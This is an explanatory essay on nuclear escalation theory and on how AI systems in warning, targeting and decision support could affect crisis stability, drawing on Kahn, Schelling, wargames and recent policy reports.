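# Escalation theory and artificial intelligence in nuclear forces

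## Nuclear deterrence, escalation and the uses of AI in nuclear forces

Escalation theory, a part of strategic studies, explains how a confrontation between states grows in intensity or scope, and in particular how nuclear-armed states could slide from a crisis into a nuclear war that neither side wanted. American strategists developed most of it in the 1950s and 1960s, as the United States and the Soviet Union each acquired the means to destroy the other. Escalation theorists now study artificial intelligence (AI) because armed forces use it, or plan to, for tasks that inform nuclear decisions, such as reading sensor data, finding targets and drafting plans.

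Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In October 2025, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, estimated stockpiles of about 4,309 warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 600 for China, whose stockpile is growing fastest. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) expresses doubt that arms control built for two superpowers can be adapted to three nuclear peers.

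### Deterrence and stability

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to do something by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. Suppose a state expects to gain G from an attack and believes the victim will retaliate with probability p, inflicting harm C. The threat deters the state if p × C is larger than G. The threat's credibility is how likely the state thinks it is to be carried out, which is p. Nuclear weapons make C so large that even a modest p may be enough, but only if the victim still has weapons to retaliate with after the attack.

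Second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage, is therefore important to deterrence. Unacceptable damage has never had a firm definition. In the late 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, put it at the loss of a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. States protect their retaliatory forces by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them about on trucks, burying them in hardened silos or keeping bombers ready to take off. When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, they are in a state of mutual vulnerability, in which neither can disarm the other or save its own cities. Most deterrence theorists regard this as grim but fairly stable, since striking first gains nothing. Counterforce, which means attacking an adversary's nuclear forces or their command systems rather than its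 cities, threatens that stability.

In the inequality above, the alternative to attacking is peace, which may be wrong in a crisis. A leader who thinks the enemy is about to strike anyway is choosing between starting a war and being attacked first, and starting it can seem less disastrous. Crisis stability is the absence of this pressure to strike first during a confrontation. Arms-race stability concerns peacetime and exists when neither rival sees much reason to build more or better weapons in response to the other.

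Crisis stability and arms race stability can conflict. A state that fears for its missiles might double the number of its silos. This would make its retaliation more certain, which helps crisis stability, but its neighbour might see a bigger arsenal and build more warheads. Strategic stability covers both concepts, and means that nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike first or to build up arms against each other. A June 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, defines it more narrowly as the lack of any incentive to launch a first nuclear strike. The claim that a technology is "destabilising" therefore depends on which kind of stability is meant.

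### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a government intends to escalate. For example, a state losing a conventional war might fire one nuclear weapon at a military target to frighten its opponent into stopping.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state acts deliberately but doesn't realize that its adversary will see the act as escalation. For example, an air force might bomb a radar to clear a path for its aircraft, unaware that the enemy also relies on that radar for warning of nuclear attack. The enemy might then conclude that a nuclear strike is coming.

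Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority intended. In March 2022 India fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it might have if the same error had happened during a war.

A launch ordered on a false alarm is hard to classify under this scheme. The leader intends to give the order but believes that the war has already begun. Under the definitions here, the launch is inadvertent because the leader does not see that the order itself starts the nuclear war. Under SIPRI's wording, "mistaken" actions are accidental, and many writers would agree, since a faulty sensor triggered the events. The label matters little as long as one remembers that a human decision and a technical fault can both be necessary causes of the same disaster.

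### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first large AI project, sets out the American doctrine in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He distinguishes the president's authority over nuclear operations (NC2, without "communications") from the equipment, procedures and people through which the president exercises it (NC3). American doctrine divides the work into five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces after a decision. The first two continue all year, while the other three may have to be completed within half an hour.

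The table below gives rough times for an attack by land-based missiles from Russia on the continental United States. The government keeps the exact procedures secret, and these figures come from public accounts by former officers and officials.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Missiles leave their silos. They will take about 30 minutes to arrive. |
| About 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket exhaust. |
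| 2 to 5 | Crews at the North American Aerospace Defense Command check the data and report how confident they are that an attack is under way. |
| 5 to 10 | The Pentagon's command centre opens a conference call with the president and senior advisers. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, describes the options. |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the warheads, which gives a second source of evidence that works on different physics. |
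| Up to about 20 | The president decides and proves his identity with a code. The command centre sends out a short coded order. |
| 20 to 25 | Crews of land-based missiles launch within a minute or two of receiving a valid order. Submarines need around a quarter of an hour. |
| About 30 | The attacking warheads land. |

Public estimates usually put the president's decision time at six to ten minutes. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, leaving almost no time to decide. The officers on the call check that the order comes from the president, but none of them can veto it.

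The time pressure applies only to launch on warning, which means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before it lands. The United States keeps this option but does not require a president to use it. A president could wait, because US submarines at sea would survive a first strike. Shanahan points out that in other circumstances leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate. An AI tool that saves thirty seconds is therefore very useful for a launch-on-warning decision but almost useless when leaders have days to decide.

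Russian practice broadly resembles American practice. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a communications briefcase, and outsiders are unsure whether the president can act without the other two. Russia has had fewer warning satellites than the United States and has relied more on radar, which detects missiles later than satellites do. Its published doctrine lists reliable data on incoming ballistic missiles among the conditions for nuclear use. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for passing on a launch order if the leadership is dead.

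For decades, China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. Its declared policy is no first use, whereas Russia and the United States, according to SIPRI, reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first against a broad range of threats. China's posture seems to be changing. The Pentagon's annual reports describe new silos, warning satellites and large radars, and a move towards launch on warning.

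### Rules, trained classifiers and language models

Writers on this subject use "AI" for at least three technologies that fail in different ways.

The oldest form of AI in nuclear forces is rule-based automation. Engineers write rules, for instance that an object above a certain speed on a certain kind of path counts as a possible missile, and a computer applies them. Computers have done this in warning systems since the Cold War. When such a system fails, an investigator can usually trace the fault to a rule or to a case that no rule covered.

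Machine learning replaces the written rules with examples. Engineers collect recordings that people have labelled as "missile" or "not a missile", and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. The program typically produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which an alarm goes off. A lower threshold misses fewer real missiles but raises more false alarms. RSIS identifies data as the main weakness for nuclear purposes, because training needs large and accurate collections of examples and secrecy keeps nuclear data scarce. No one has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, so engineers have to use test flights and space launches instead. RSIS warns that a trained system could misread space debris or a routine rocket launch as an attack, because the real world contains inputs that were missing from the training set.

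Large language models are also products of machine learning, but they produce text. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then to follow instructions, so they can summarise reports, answer questions and draft options. With added software they become agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Engineers can estimate a missile classifier's error rate on test data, but it is much harder to say what the error rate of a two-page assessment of an enemy's intentions would be. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that language models were too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. The models have improved since then, but their assessments of an enemy's intentions are still hard to check, even when they are better written.

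RSIS uses the word "AI" only for systems trained on data. By that definition, nuclear forces have used automation for decades but hardly any AI, whereas by a looser definition they have used AI since the 1960s. Some of the disagreement over whether AI is "already in" nuclear command results from these differing definitions.

### What is in use and what is proposed

Some of the disagreement is real, however. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* said that AI was already entering parts of the nuclear enterprise, listing intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. The nuclear enterprise comprises the weapons, sensors, communications,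 plans, organisations and people by which a state holds and could use nuclear arms. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) went further and described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to bring AI into nuclear command and control.

Both organisations campaign to reduce nuclear danger, and the statements concern broad categories of use. Scharre and Depp (2026) are more reserved, saying in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The accounts are more compatible than they seem, because AI can also enter nuclear forces indirectly, through systems next to the nuclear ones. Shanahan himself thought this "all but certain". The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more sensors and networks feed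 into them.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the American early-warning system as semi-automated. Computers detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it was a missile. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to detect broken sensors by looking for odd patterns in their readings.

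A newer project is still only a request to industry. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon wants to use AI to reduce confusion in missile defence. The buyer is its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. InternetUA's *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, gives the specification. The "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports, some of them secret, into one picture, and issue warnings with a level of confidence attached. New data should reach the screen within five seconds, and preferably two. The system should support uses ranging from helping analysts to automated control, and pass its results directly to other machines. Five seconds is a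 tiny share of the half hour in the table above, most of which goes on flight, human checking and getting people to a telephone, so such a system would help more by making the picture clearer than by producing it faster.

Missile defence shares sensors with nuclear warning. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences, according to SIPRI. Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, would add interceptors in orbit. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's procurement arm, says that existing defences, space-based tracking and new interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence". It awarded 20 agreements to 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026 and aims to demonstrate an interceptor capability by 2028. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior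 officers also see a key role for AI in the command system. Most of this does not exist yet, and none of it gives software a part in nuclear launch.

The armed forces do, by contrast, use AI for intelligence and tracking. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, sifts footage from drones and satellites. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that military leaders credit it with greatly reducing the time needed to find and strike targets, but also that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested. Scharre and Depp say that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its 2026 operations in Iran. These uses are conventional. The nuclear equivalent would be continuous tracking of an adversary's mobile missiles and submarines, which Shanahan treats as an especially destabilising future scenario.

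Public evidence on the use of AI in nuclear planning and the drafting of options consists mainly of declared intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with AI subordinate to human authority. This is slightly at odds with Shanahan's remark, in an article that quotes the same testimony, that no state intends to put AI directly into its formal procedures. Cotton may have meant staff work done before the formal procedure starts, but his statement does not make this clear. The software in question is a decision-support system, which assembles information, forecasts or options for a human who decides. Such software can influence a choice well before anyone asks the president to make one.

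The uses of AI in communications, cyber defence and maintenance are less contested. Scharre and Depp name the cybersecurity of NC3 as an area where work on AI has continued, and RSIS mentions predicting which components will fail. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*, the Air Force would like a single AI interface to the maintenance records of its Minuteman III missiles, which are now spread across some 60 disconnected systems. The interface is only an aspiration, and it has little to do with escalation, except that a better-maintained force is less likely to misfire or stop responding.

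No government has announced an AI adviser to its head of state on nuclear matters. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) cites a 2018 RAND Corporation study's view that an AI could fill an advisory role by 2040. AI could influence nuclear decisions sooner through informal use. In March 2026, the Pentagon began letting its staff build their own assistants on Google's Gemini model (NatSecPulse, *Defense Tech Signal Wednesday*, 2026). These assistants are for general work, but an analyst may use one to summarise a file, and the summary may go into an assessment that reaches people weighing nuclear options who don't know a language model was involved. Shanahan regards this as a more immediate and underestimated risk, and wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

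Automated launch is the use of AI that most alarms the public, and it has the least evidence behind it. Several nuclear powers have said that humans will keep control of the launch decision. Perry World House observes that governments have readily disavowed machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, though none has formally committed to renouncing them. A weapon that steers itself after launch can still depend on humans to launch it. Russia's Poseidon, for example, is a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly steer itself once deployed.

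Nearly all of this evidence is American. RSIS found that recent US and Chinese AI policies do not address nuclear command, and on China it could report only that experts there debate using AI for awareness, guidance and targeting. The omission could reflect inattention or concealment. Perry World House argues that how fast militaries adopt AI matters more than how fast AI advances, and that they adopt it slowly. This is probably right for warning systems, which take years to buy and certify, but less convincing for AI office assistants, which spread as soon as someone grants access.

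### How these uses could affect escalation

Escalation theory suggests several ways in which AI could raise or lower the danger of nuclear war:

- **Speed:** faster analysis could leave leaders more of the available minutes to think, or it could lead each side to act sooner for fear that the other will.
- **First-strike incentives:** better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles could convince one side that it can disarm the other, and make the other afraid of waiting.
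- **False alarms:** trained software could filter out spurious missile tracks, or make new kinds of error that operators accept because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.
- **Spillover from conventional war:** conventional and cyber attacks planned or steered with AI could hit sensors and command systems on which nuclear forces also depend.
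- **Threats:** a state that hands part of a threat to a machine might be believed more readily, which is why Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think AI could make nuclear threats more effective, but it would also run a greater risk of carrying out the threat by mistake.
- **Signals:** an adversary who cannot tell whether a person or a program chose a move will find it harder to read that move as a warning or as restraint.
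- **Misperception:** AI advice could correct a leader's false picture of the enemy, or repeat that picture back with more confidence than the evidence allows.

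## Escalation ladders, thresholds and the speed of machines

Knowing the steps of escalation helps in judging whether AI would speed it up. The best-known list comes from Herman Kahn, an American physicist turned nuclear strategist. In *On Escalation* (1965), he arranged the possible moves in a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union as a ladder, with forty-four rungs and six thresholds according to a review in the Harvard Crimson (1965). The bottom rung is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and the top is "spasm war", in which a state fires its whole arsenal.

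The six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. The table follows the transcription in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, a page for players of military simulations. Kahn used "central" to mean war on the superpowers' own territory.

| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Example | Threshold crossed on the way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | A solemn public declaration | None |
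| 4–9 | Traditional crises | A show of force | Reluctance to rock the boat |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | A large conventional war | Belief that nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | A nuclear strike meant as a warning | No nuclear use |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | A nuclear strike on a dam in the enemy's homeland | Sparing of homelands |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | A large attack on the enemy's nuclear forces | No all-out war |
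| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | The destruction of cities in turn | Sparing of cities |

Kahn put "barely nuclear war" at rung 15, below the threshold for nuclear use. He had in mind a weapon that went off by accident or without authority, or one that a government used while pretending it was an accident. He presumed that both sides would accept this as a limited episode. A nuclear explosion does not necessarily cross the nuclear threshold on his ladder, because it matters whether the other side thinks it was deliberate.

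Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn helped to found, has collected passages in which he calls the ladder a list of options and denies that states must follow any particular path up it. He had earlier been less confident that leaders could stop partway. Prospect notes that in 1960 he wrote as though escalation would probably be uncontrollable, and that the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 suggested otherwise.

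### Escalation dominance

Kahn thought that a state could keep a war limited through escalation dominance. *Dancing with the Bear* (Morgan, 2012) quotes his definition of this as a capacity to enjoy "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". Suppose state A is losing a conventional war against state B. A could use a few small nuclear weapons against B's army, and B has no similar weapons. B could reply only by attacking A's cities, which would lead A to destroy B's. B would do better to stop fighting, and if its leaders realise this in advance, A may only have to threaten to use the weapons. The argument requires that A can escalate in a way that harms B, that B cannot do the same in return, and that B knows both things.

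These conditions are rarely all met. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found that attempts at dominance more often provoked the weaker side to escalate in some other way. For example, the United States could defeat almost any army in the field, but insurgents gained an advantage from its reluctance to kill civilians or lose soldiers. The study also notes that dominance is easiest to achieve against a state without nuclear weapons, where escalation is least dangerous anyway.

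AI might therefore fail to bring the quick, controlled victories that some hope for. Better targeting and faster planning might give a state dominance on the conventional rungs of the ladder, but a nuclear-armed opponent who is losing there has a reason to escalate to nuclear weapons.

### Lines that both sides recognise

Thomas Schelling, an economist working on the same problems at the same time, treated limited war as a form of bargaining. Both sides want to avoid the worst outcome, but they can rarely negotiate openly, so each has to infer the other's limits from what it does and refrains from doing. Schelling argued that such tacit bargains tend to settle on limits that stand out. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station because they expected the other person to think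 of it too. Borders, rivers and differences in kind can work the same way in war. Two armies can settle on "no gas" without talking, but they could hardly settle on "a little gas" because they would have to agree on how much, where and against whom.

The line between conventional and nuclear weapons is a good test of both accounts. It isn't based on destructive power, since the smallest nuclear warheads do less damage than a large conventional air raid. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 was about as destructive as the bombing of Hiroshima, but, as *Dangerous Thresholds* notes, American and Japanese leaders saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. Since then states have kept to the line even when fighting enemies who had no nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Fear of a nuclear reply from the enemy can't fully explain that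 restraint, but Schelling's account can, because "no nuclear weapons at all" is the only limit both sides can recognise without discussion.

Kahn accepted most of this. He borrowed the word "firebreak" from the Pentagon official Alain Enthoven for a threshold so widely recognised that escalation tends to pause there, and he wrote that no line other than the one between conventional and nuclear war was "so clear, so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion". He was more specific than Schelling about how such a line could weaken. In the passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he argues that two or three nuclear uses would weaken the threshold, and that uncontrolled escalation would be more likely after the second or third use than after the first. Some cases near the line are also ambiguous. An army might mistake a very large conventional explosion for a small nuclear one, and some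 people might not regard a nuclear detonation in space to disable satellites as nuclear war.

### Rivals with different ladders

The standard objection to Kahn is that the two sides do not share one ladder. According to Morgan, the metaphor assumes that escalation happens in separate steps which both sides can see, that they agree about which step they are on, and that they control their forces well enough to move up or down at will. Arms Control Wonk (2009) adds that Kahn relied heavily on rational choice, and that people might not choose rationally after a nuclear explosion.

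A case from Bosnia shows how the first two assumptions can fail. In 1995 NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an attack on Bosnian Serb air defences because the missiles suited the task. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of Tomahawks in the war as a major escalation. As for control, states often escalate without meaning to, but "you cannot fall up a ladder", as *Dangerous Thresholds* remarks. It suggests comparing escalation to crossing a steep ravine, where the bottom is the worst war and a climber can slip down more easily than climb back up.

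Kahn's defenders can reply that he said much of this first. In a chapter of *On Escalation* on the defects of the metaphor, he concedes that Soviet leaders would probably picture a different ladder. A list of options is useful for planning even if the enemy has a different one. A stronger reply, from Schelling's work, is that rivals only need to recognize the same few conspicuous lines and can disagree about the forty-odd rungs in between. Governments can also announce their lines. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the United States warned Saddam Hussein against using chemical weapons, and he did not use them.

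The replies work for familiar thresholds. They are less convincing for new kinds of attack, because a government may not know its own threshold until somebody crosses it. In 2008 the RAND team thought even American leaders could not say how they would respond if someone deliberately destroyed their satellites.

### The stability-instability paradox

A firm nuclear threshold may make fighting below it more likely. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, set out this idea in a 1965 essay. If two states can each destroy the other, and both know it, neither expects the other to start an all-out war over a small provocation. Each may then feel freer to provoke. Later writers called this the stability-instability paradox, because stability at the top of the ladder produces instability further down.

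India and Pakistan are the usual example. In the spring of 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied heights near Kargil on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India fought for about ten weeks to drive them off and lost some 500 soldiers, but it ordered its aircraft not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew under American pressure. Pakistan's boldness and India's restraint both fit Snyder's argument.

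The fighting of May 2025 fits less well. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, including in Punjab, the country's most populous province. Over four days, the two states sent large numbers of drones against each other and struck each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire. It is reassuring that they stopped well short of nuclear use, but the Line of Control, which Indian aircraft had respected in 1999, no longer limited where India would strike. If each crisis starts at the level of force the last one reached, later crises will start closer to the nuclear threshold.

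Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, describes two ways to read such cases. On the "red-line" model, the nuclear stalemate limits escalation, so states can fight below the nuclear threshold with negligible risk. On the "brinkmanship" model, every such fight carries an unavoidable risk of nuclear war, which states accept or exploit to win concessions. Two cases are too few to show which model is right. Johnson also cites researchers who warn that most of the evidence comes from India and Pakistan or from the Cold War, and others who suggest that causation runs the other way, since states with violent rivalries are the ones that seek nuclear weapons.

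Johnson argues that AI strengthens the case for the brinkmanship model. AI-enabled weapons would leave less time to deliberate, make a fast-moving battle harder to follow, and add new ways for people and machines to misunderstand each other. He illustrates this with two fictional wars over Taiwan in 2030. In the first, a Taiwanese patrol boat sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel in a collision at 6.30 in the morning. Cyberattacks and false reports follow. At 7.20 an American decision-support system recommends a show of force, and five minutes later the White House sends a bomber. A Chinese system classifies American preparations as a coming attack and recommends a pre-emptive conventional strike, which Chinese leaders approve at 7.50. At 7.55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. Neither side uses a fully autonomous weapon, and people approve the decisive steps. In the second,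 a Chinese drone swarm cut off from its controllers disables an American carrier, and the war escalates to a nuclear explosion high above the sea off Hawaii.

Johnson says that the stories illustrate and do not predict, but he also concludes that they support the brinkmanship model. They can't support it, because he chose how they end. The first depends on leaders approving an attack on a nuclear power within five minutes of a machine's advice, and the dispute is about whether real leaders would do that. The stories are better evidence that the whole sequence can go wrong without any single system malfunctioning badly. This is compatible with a separate RAND study for the US Air Force, which found that a single technology seldom causes deterrence to fail, and that the risk is greatest when several together worsen older sources of failure.

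Johnson also cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that better brakes would not make the game of chicken safer because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other as much as before. Leaders with better AI warning systems might likewise take more risks. This argument applies to dangers that leaders create on purpose, since better brakes do help prevent accidents that neither driver wanted.

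### Acts with no agreed rung

The rungs of Kahn's escalation ladder describe acts whose meaning had settled over decades or centuries, such as mobilising an army or closing an embassy. Armed forces that use AI will do things, and have things done to them, that have no settled place on the ladder.

Uncrewed vehicles may add a low rung to the escalation ladder, on which states can fight without deaths. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An article on The Forge, an Australian military education site, argues the opposite, that lower risk to one's own people is a moral hazard that tempts decision-makers into more aggressive acts. It adds that outsiders will struggle to tell a machine's error from a deliberate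 attack. Both effects can be real. A state may tolerate the loss of one drone but not of ten, and its rival cannot know the limit in advance.

Agreed rules could place such acts on the escalation ladder. According to Breaking Defense (2024), experts who played a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution concluded that Washington should lead in writing rules to keep American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles from colliding. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the 1972 agreement that the American and Soviet navies used to manage dangerous encounters at sea. The new agreement would give governments a forum to tell each other about the learning systems they deploy. Such a forum would work much like Schelling's conspicuous lines, except that the parties would have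 to draw the lines deliberately.

Tampering with an AI model or its training data is harder to place on Kahn's ladder. Suppose China discovers during a crisis that someone has tampered with the software that identifies incoming aircraft. The intruder might be spying, securing a way to cause trouble later, or preparing to attack. The tampering may also be years old and unrelated to the crisis. It could be rung 8, which includes clandestine harassment, or rung 24, which covers measures that make an opponent more vulnerable to attack. The nuclear threshold lies between the two. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that interfering with an adversary's AI could cause failures the attacker did not foresee, and that discovering a compromise would itself create uncertainty. The danger grows if nuclear forces rely on the same system.

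### Flash crashes and flash wars

Machines could also move a conflict up the known rungs of the escalation ladder too fast for anyone to stop them. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans write of "hyperwar". Both terms describe combat so fast that commanders must hand control to machines to keep up. People might then be unable to manage escalation or end the war.

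The usual analogy is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to American regulators, an investment fund used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion on an already nervous afternoon. The program matched its sales to a share of recent trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and sold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, mostly within minutes. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

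The programs largely worked as designed, and the harm came from their interaction. The same could happen with two military systems tested only separately. Rivals are unlikely to test their systems together, since neither wants to reveal how its own reacts.

The analogy fails in other respects, some of them reassuring. Trading programs had authority to trade, whereas a nuclear strike still requires a human order. Ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to move, so a military spiral at the speed of the 2010 crash is plausible mainly in cyberspace, electronic warfare and automatic defences. Even Johnson's "flash war" takes 85 minutes. Other differences make the military case worse. Exchanges can halt all traders at once, but nobody has that power over two states. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of the day's most absurd trades, whereas military losses such as a sunk ship can't be reversed.

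The more realistic worry is indirect. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that a state which fears losing a conventional war fought at machine speed might adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to launch. The article also presents the counterargument that leaders dislike limiting their own options and want to control any nuclear use themselves. According to the article, which concern prevails will probably depend on whether leaders trust their second-strike capability.

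### RAND's 2020 wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame that was an early attempt to study these effects with human players. The game was set in a future conflict in East Asia that pitted China against the United States and its allies. All of them had large numbers of autonomous systems, and players could choose how much autonomy to give them.

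The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, published an account of the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI adviser. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, which China only watched. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans did not understand the purpose of this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles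 at the allied fleet, which withdrew, and declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game, that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Players also changed their autonomy settings to show resolve. RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, which was mostly how the allies operated. It considered China's mix of machine decisions and crewed vessels the most dangerous, although this mix also gave China the initiative.

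Speed is less prominent in the Sasakawa account than RAND's conclusion suggests. The escalation seems to have come mainly from an order that the other side could not interpret and from different views of what a machine is worth. China may have regarded the destruction of uncrewed craft as a low rung on the escalation ladder, while the allies came to treat it as grounds for killing a crew. The old objection to Kahn's ladder, that opponents may rank the same act differently, now applies to attacks on machines as well.

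RAND called the study exploratory. It concerned conventional conflict, and the game ended before anyone used a nuclear weapon. There was no matching game without AI, so nobody can tell how much of the escalation AI caused. An article in War on the Rocks argues for wargames designed as experiments, with controlled variables and many repetitions. Language models now make this practical because they can play through crises many times, with the results scored on a ladder like Kahn's.

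*Algorithmic Stability* reports on a randomised set of crisis games run in early 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The level of AI capability varied between games, with no observable effect on the players' strategies. Players generally combined diplomatic, economic and other tools at every level. The randomised design makes this better evidence about cause and effect than RAND's single game. But the CSIS games examined how people plan when they are unsure how much AI a rival has, while RAND's players got into trouble only after the machines had started to act.

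## The incentive to strike first

A nuclear war could start before any machine has acted, because each side fears the other is about to attack. Schelling set out the logic in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot in self-defence if he thinks the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot first, also in self-defence, if he thinks the burglar believes this.

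### A simple model

Suppose that a state loses nothing if there is peace, 100 if it suffers a first strike, and L if it strikes first, where L includes the damage from whatever weapons the enemy has left. If the state thinks the enemy will attack with probability q, its expected loss from waiting is 100q. The state does better to strike if q is larger than L/100.

If the enemy's weapons are well hidden, L might be 90. Starting the war is then almost as bad as being struck first, and the state should strike only if it is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. If better tracking would let it destroy many more of those weapons, L might fall to 60, and the threshold would fall to 60%. A state that is 70% sure of an attack would then strike when before it would have waited, although its aims have not changed.

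The estimate q is unstable because it depends on what the enemy fears. Suppose state A thinks there is a 30% chance that state B has already decided to attack. Otherwise, B will attack only if it comes to fear A enough, which A thinks is 50% likely. A's estimate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A waits if L is 90 and strikes if L is 60. B can make the same calculation. If B concludes that A is going to strike, B's estimate rises to nearly 1, and B tries to strike first.

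Schelling treats this last step more carefully in his own model. He assigns a value of 1 to peace, 0 to a simultaneous attack, h to a successful surprise attack, and −h to suffering one. Each side also has a known probability P of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. Restraint is stable as long as P is below 1 − h for both sides. That limit is 50% if h is 0.5, but only 20% if h is 0.8.

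Schelling found that fear does not build up step by step between calm players who know these numbers. Below the limit, neither has a reason to strike, and both know it. Above it, both attack at once. Fear does build up if the players act out of nervousness or have imperfect warning systems. A frightened state will accept weaker evidence that an attack has begun, which makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. That gives the other side a reason to lower its own standard of evidence. Depending on the numbers, this process either levels off or keeps escalating.

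If Schelling is right, improvements in tracking could accumulate for years without visibly affecting a rivalry, then push it into war during one bad crisis. Even after a long peace, it would be hard to tell how close the rivalry was to that point.

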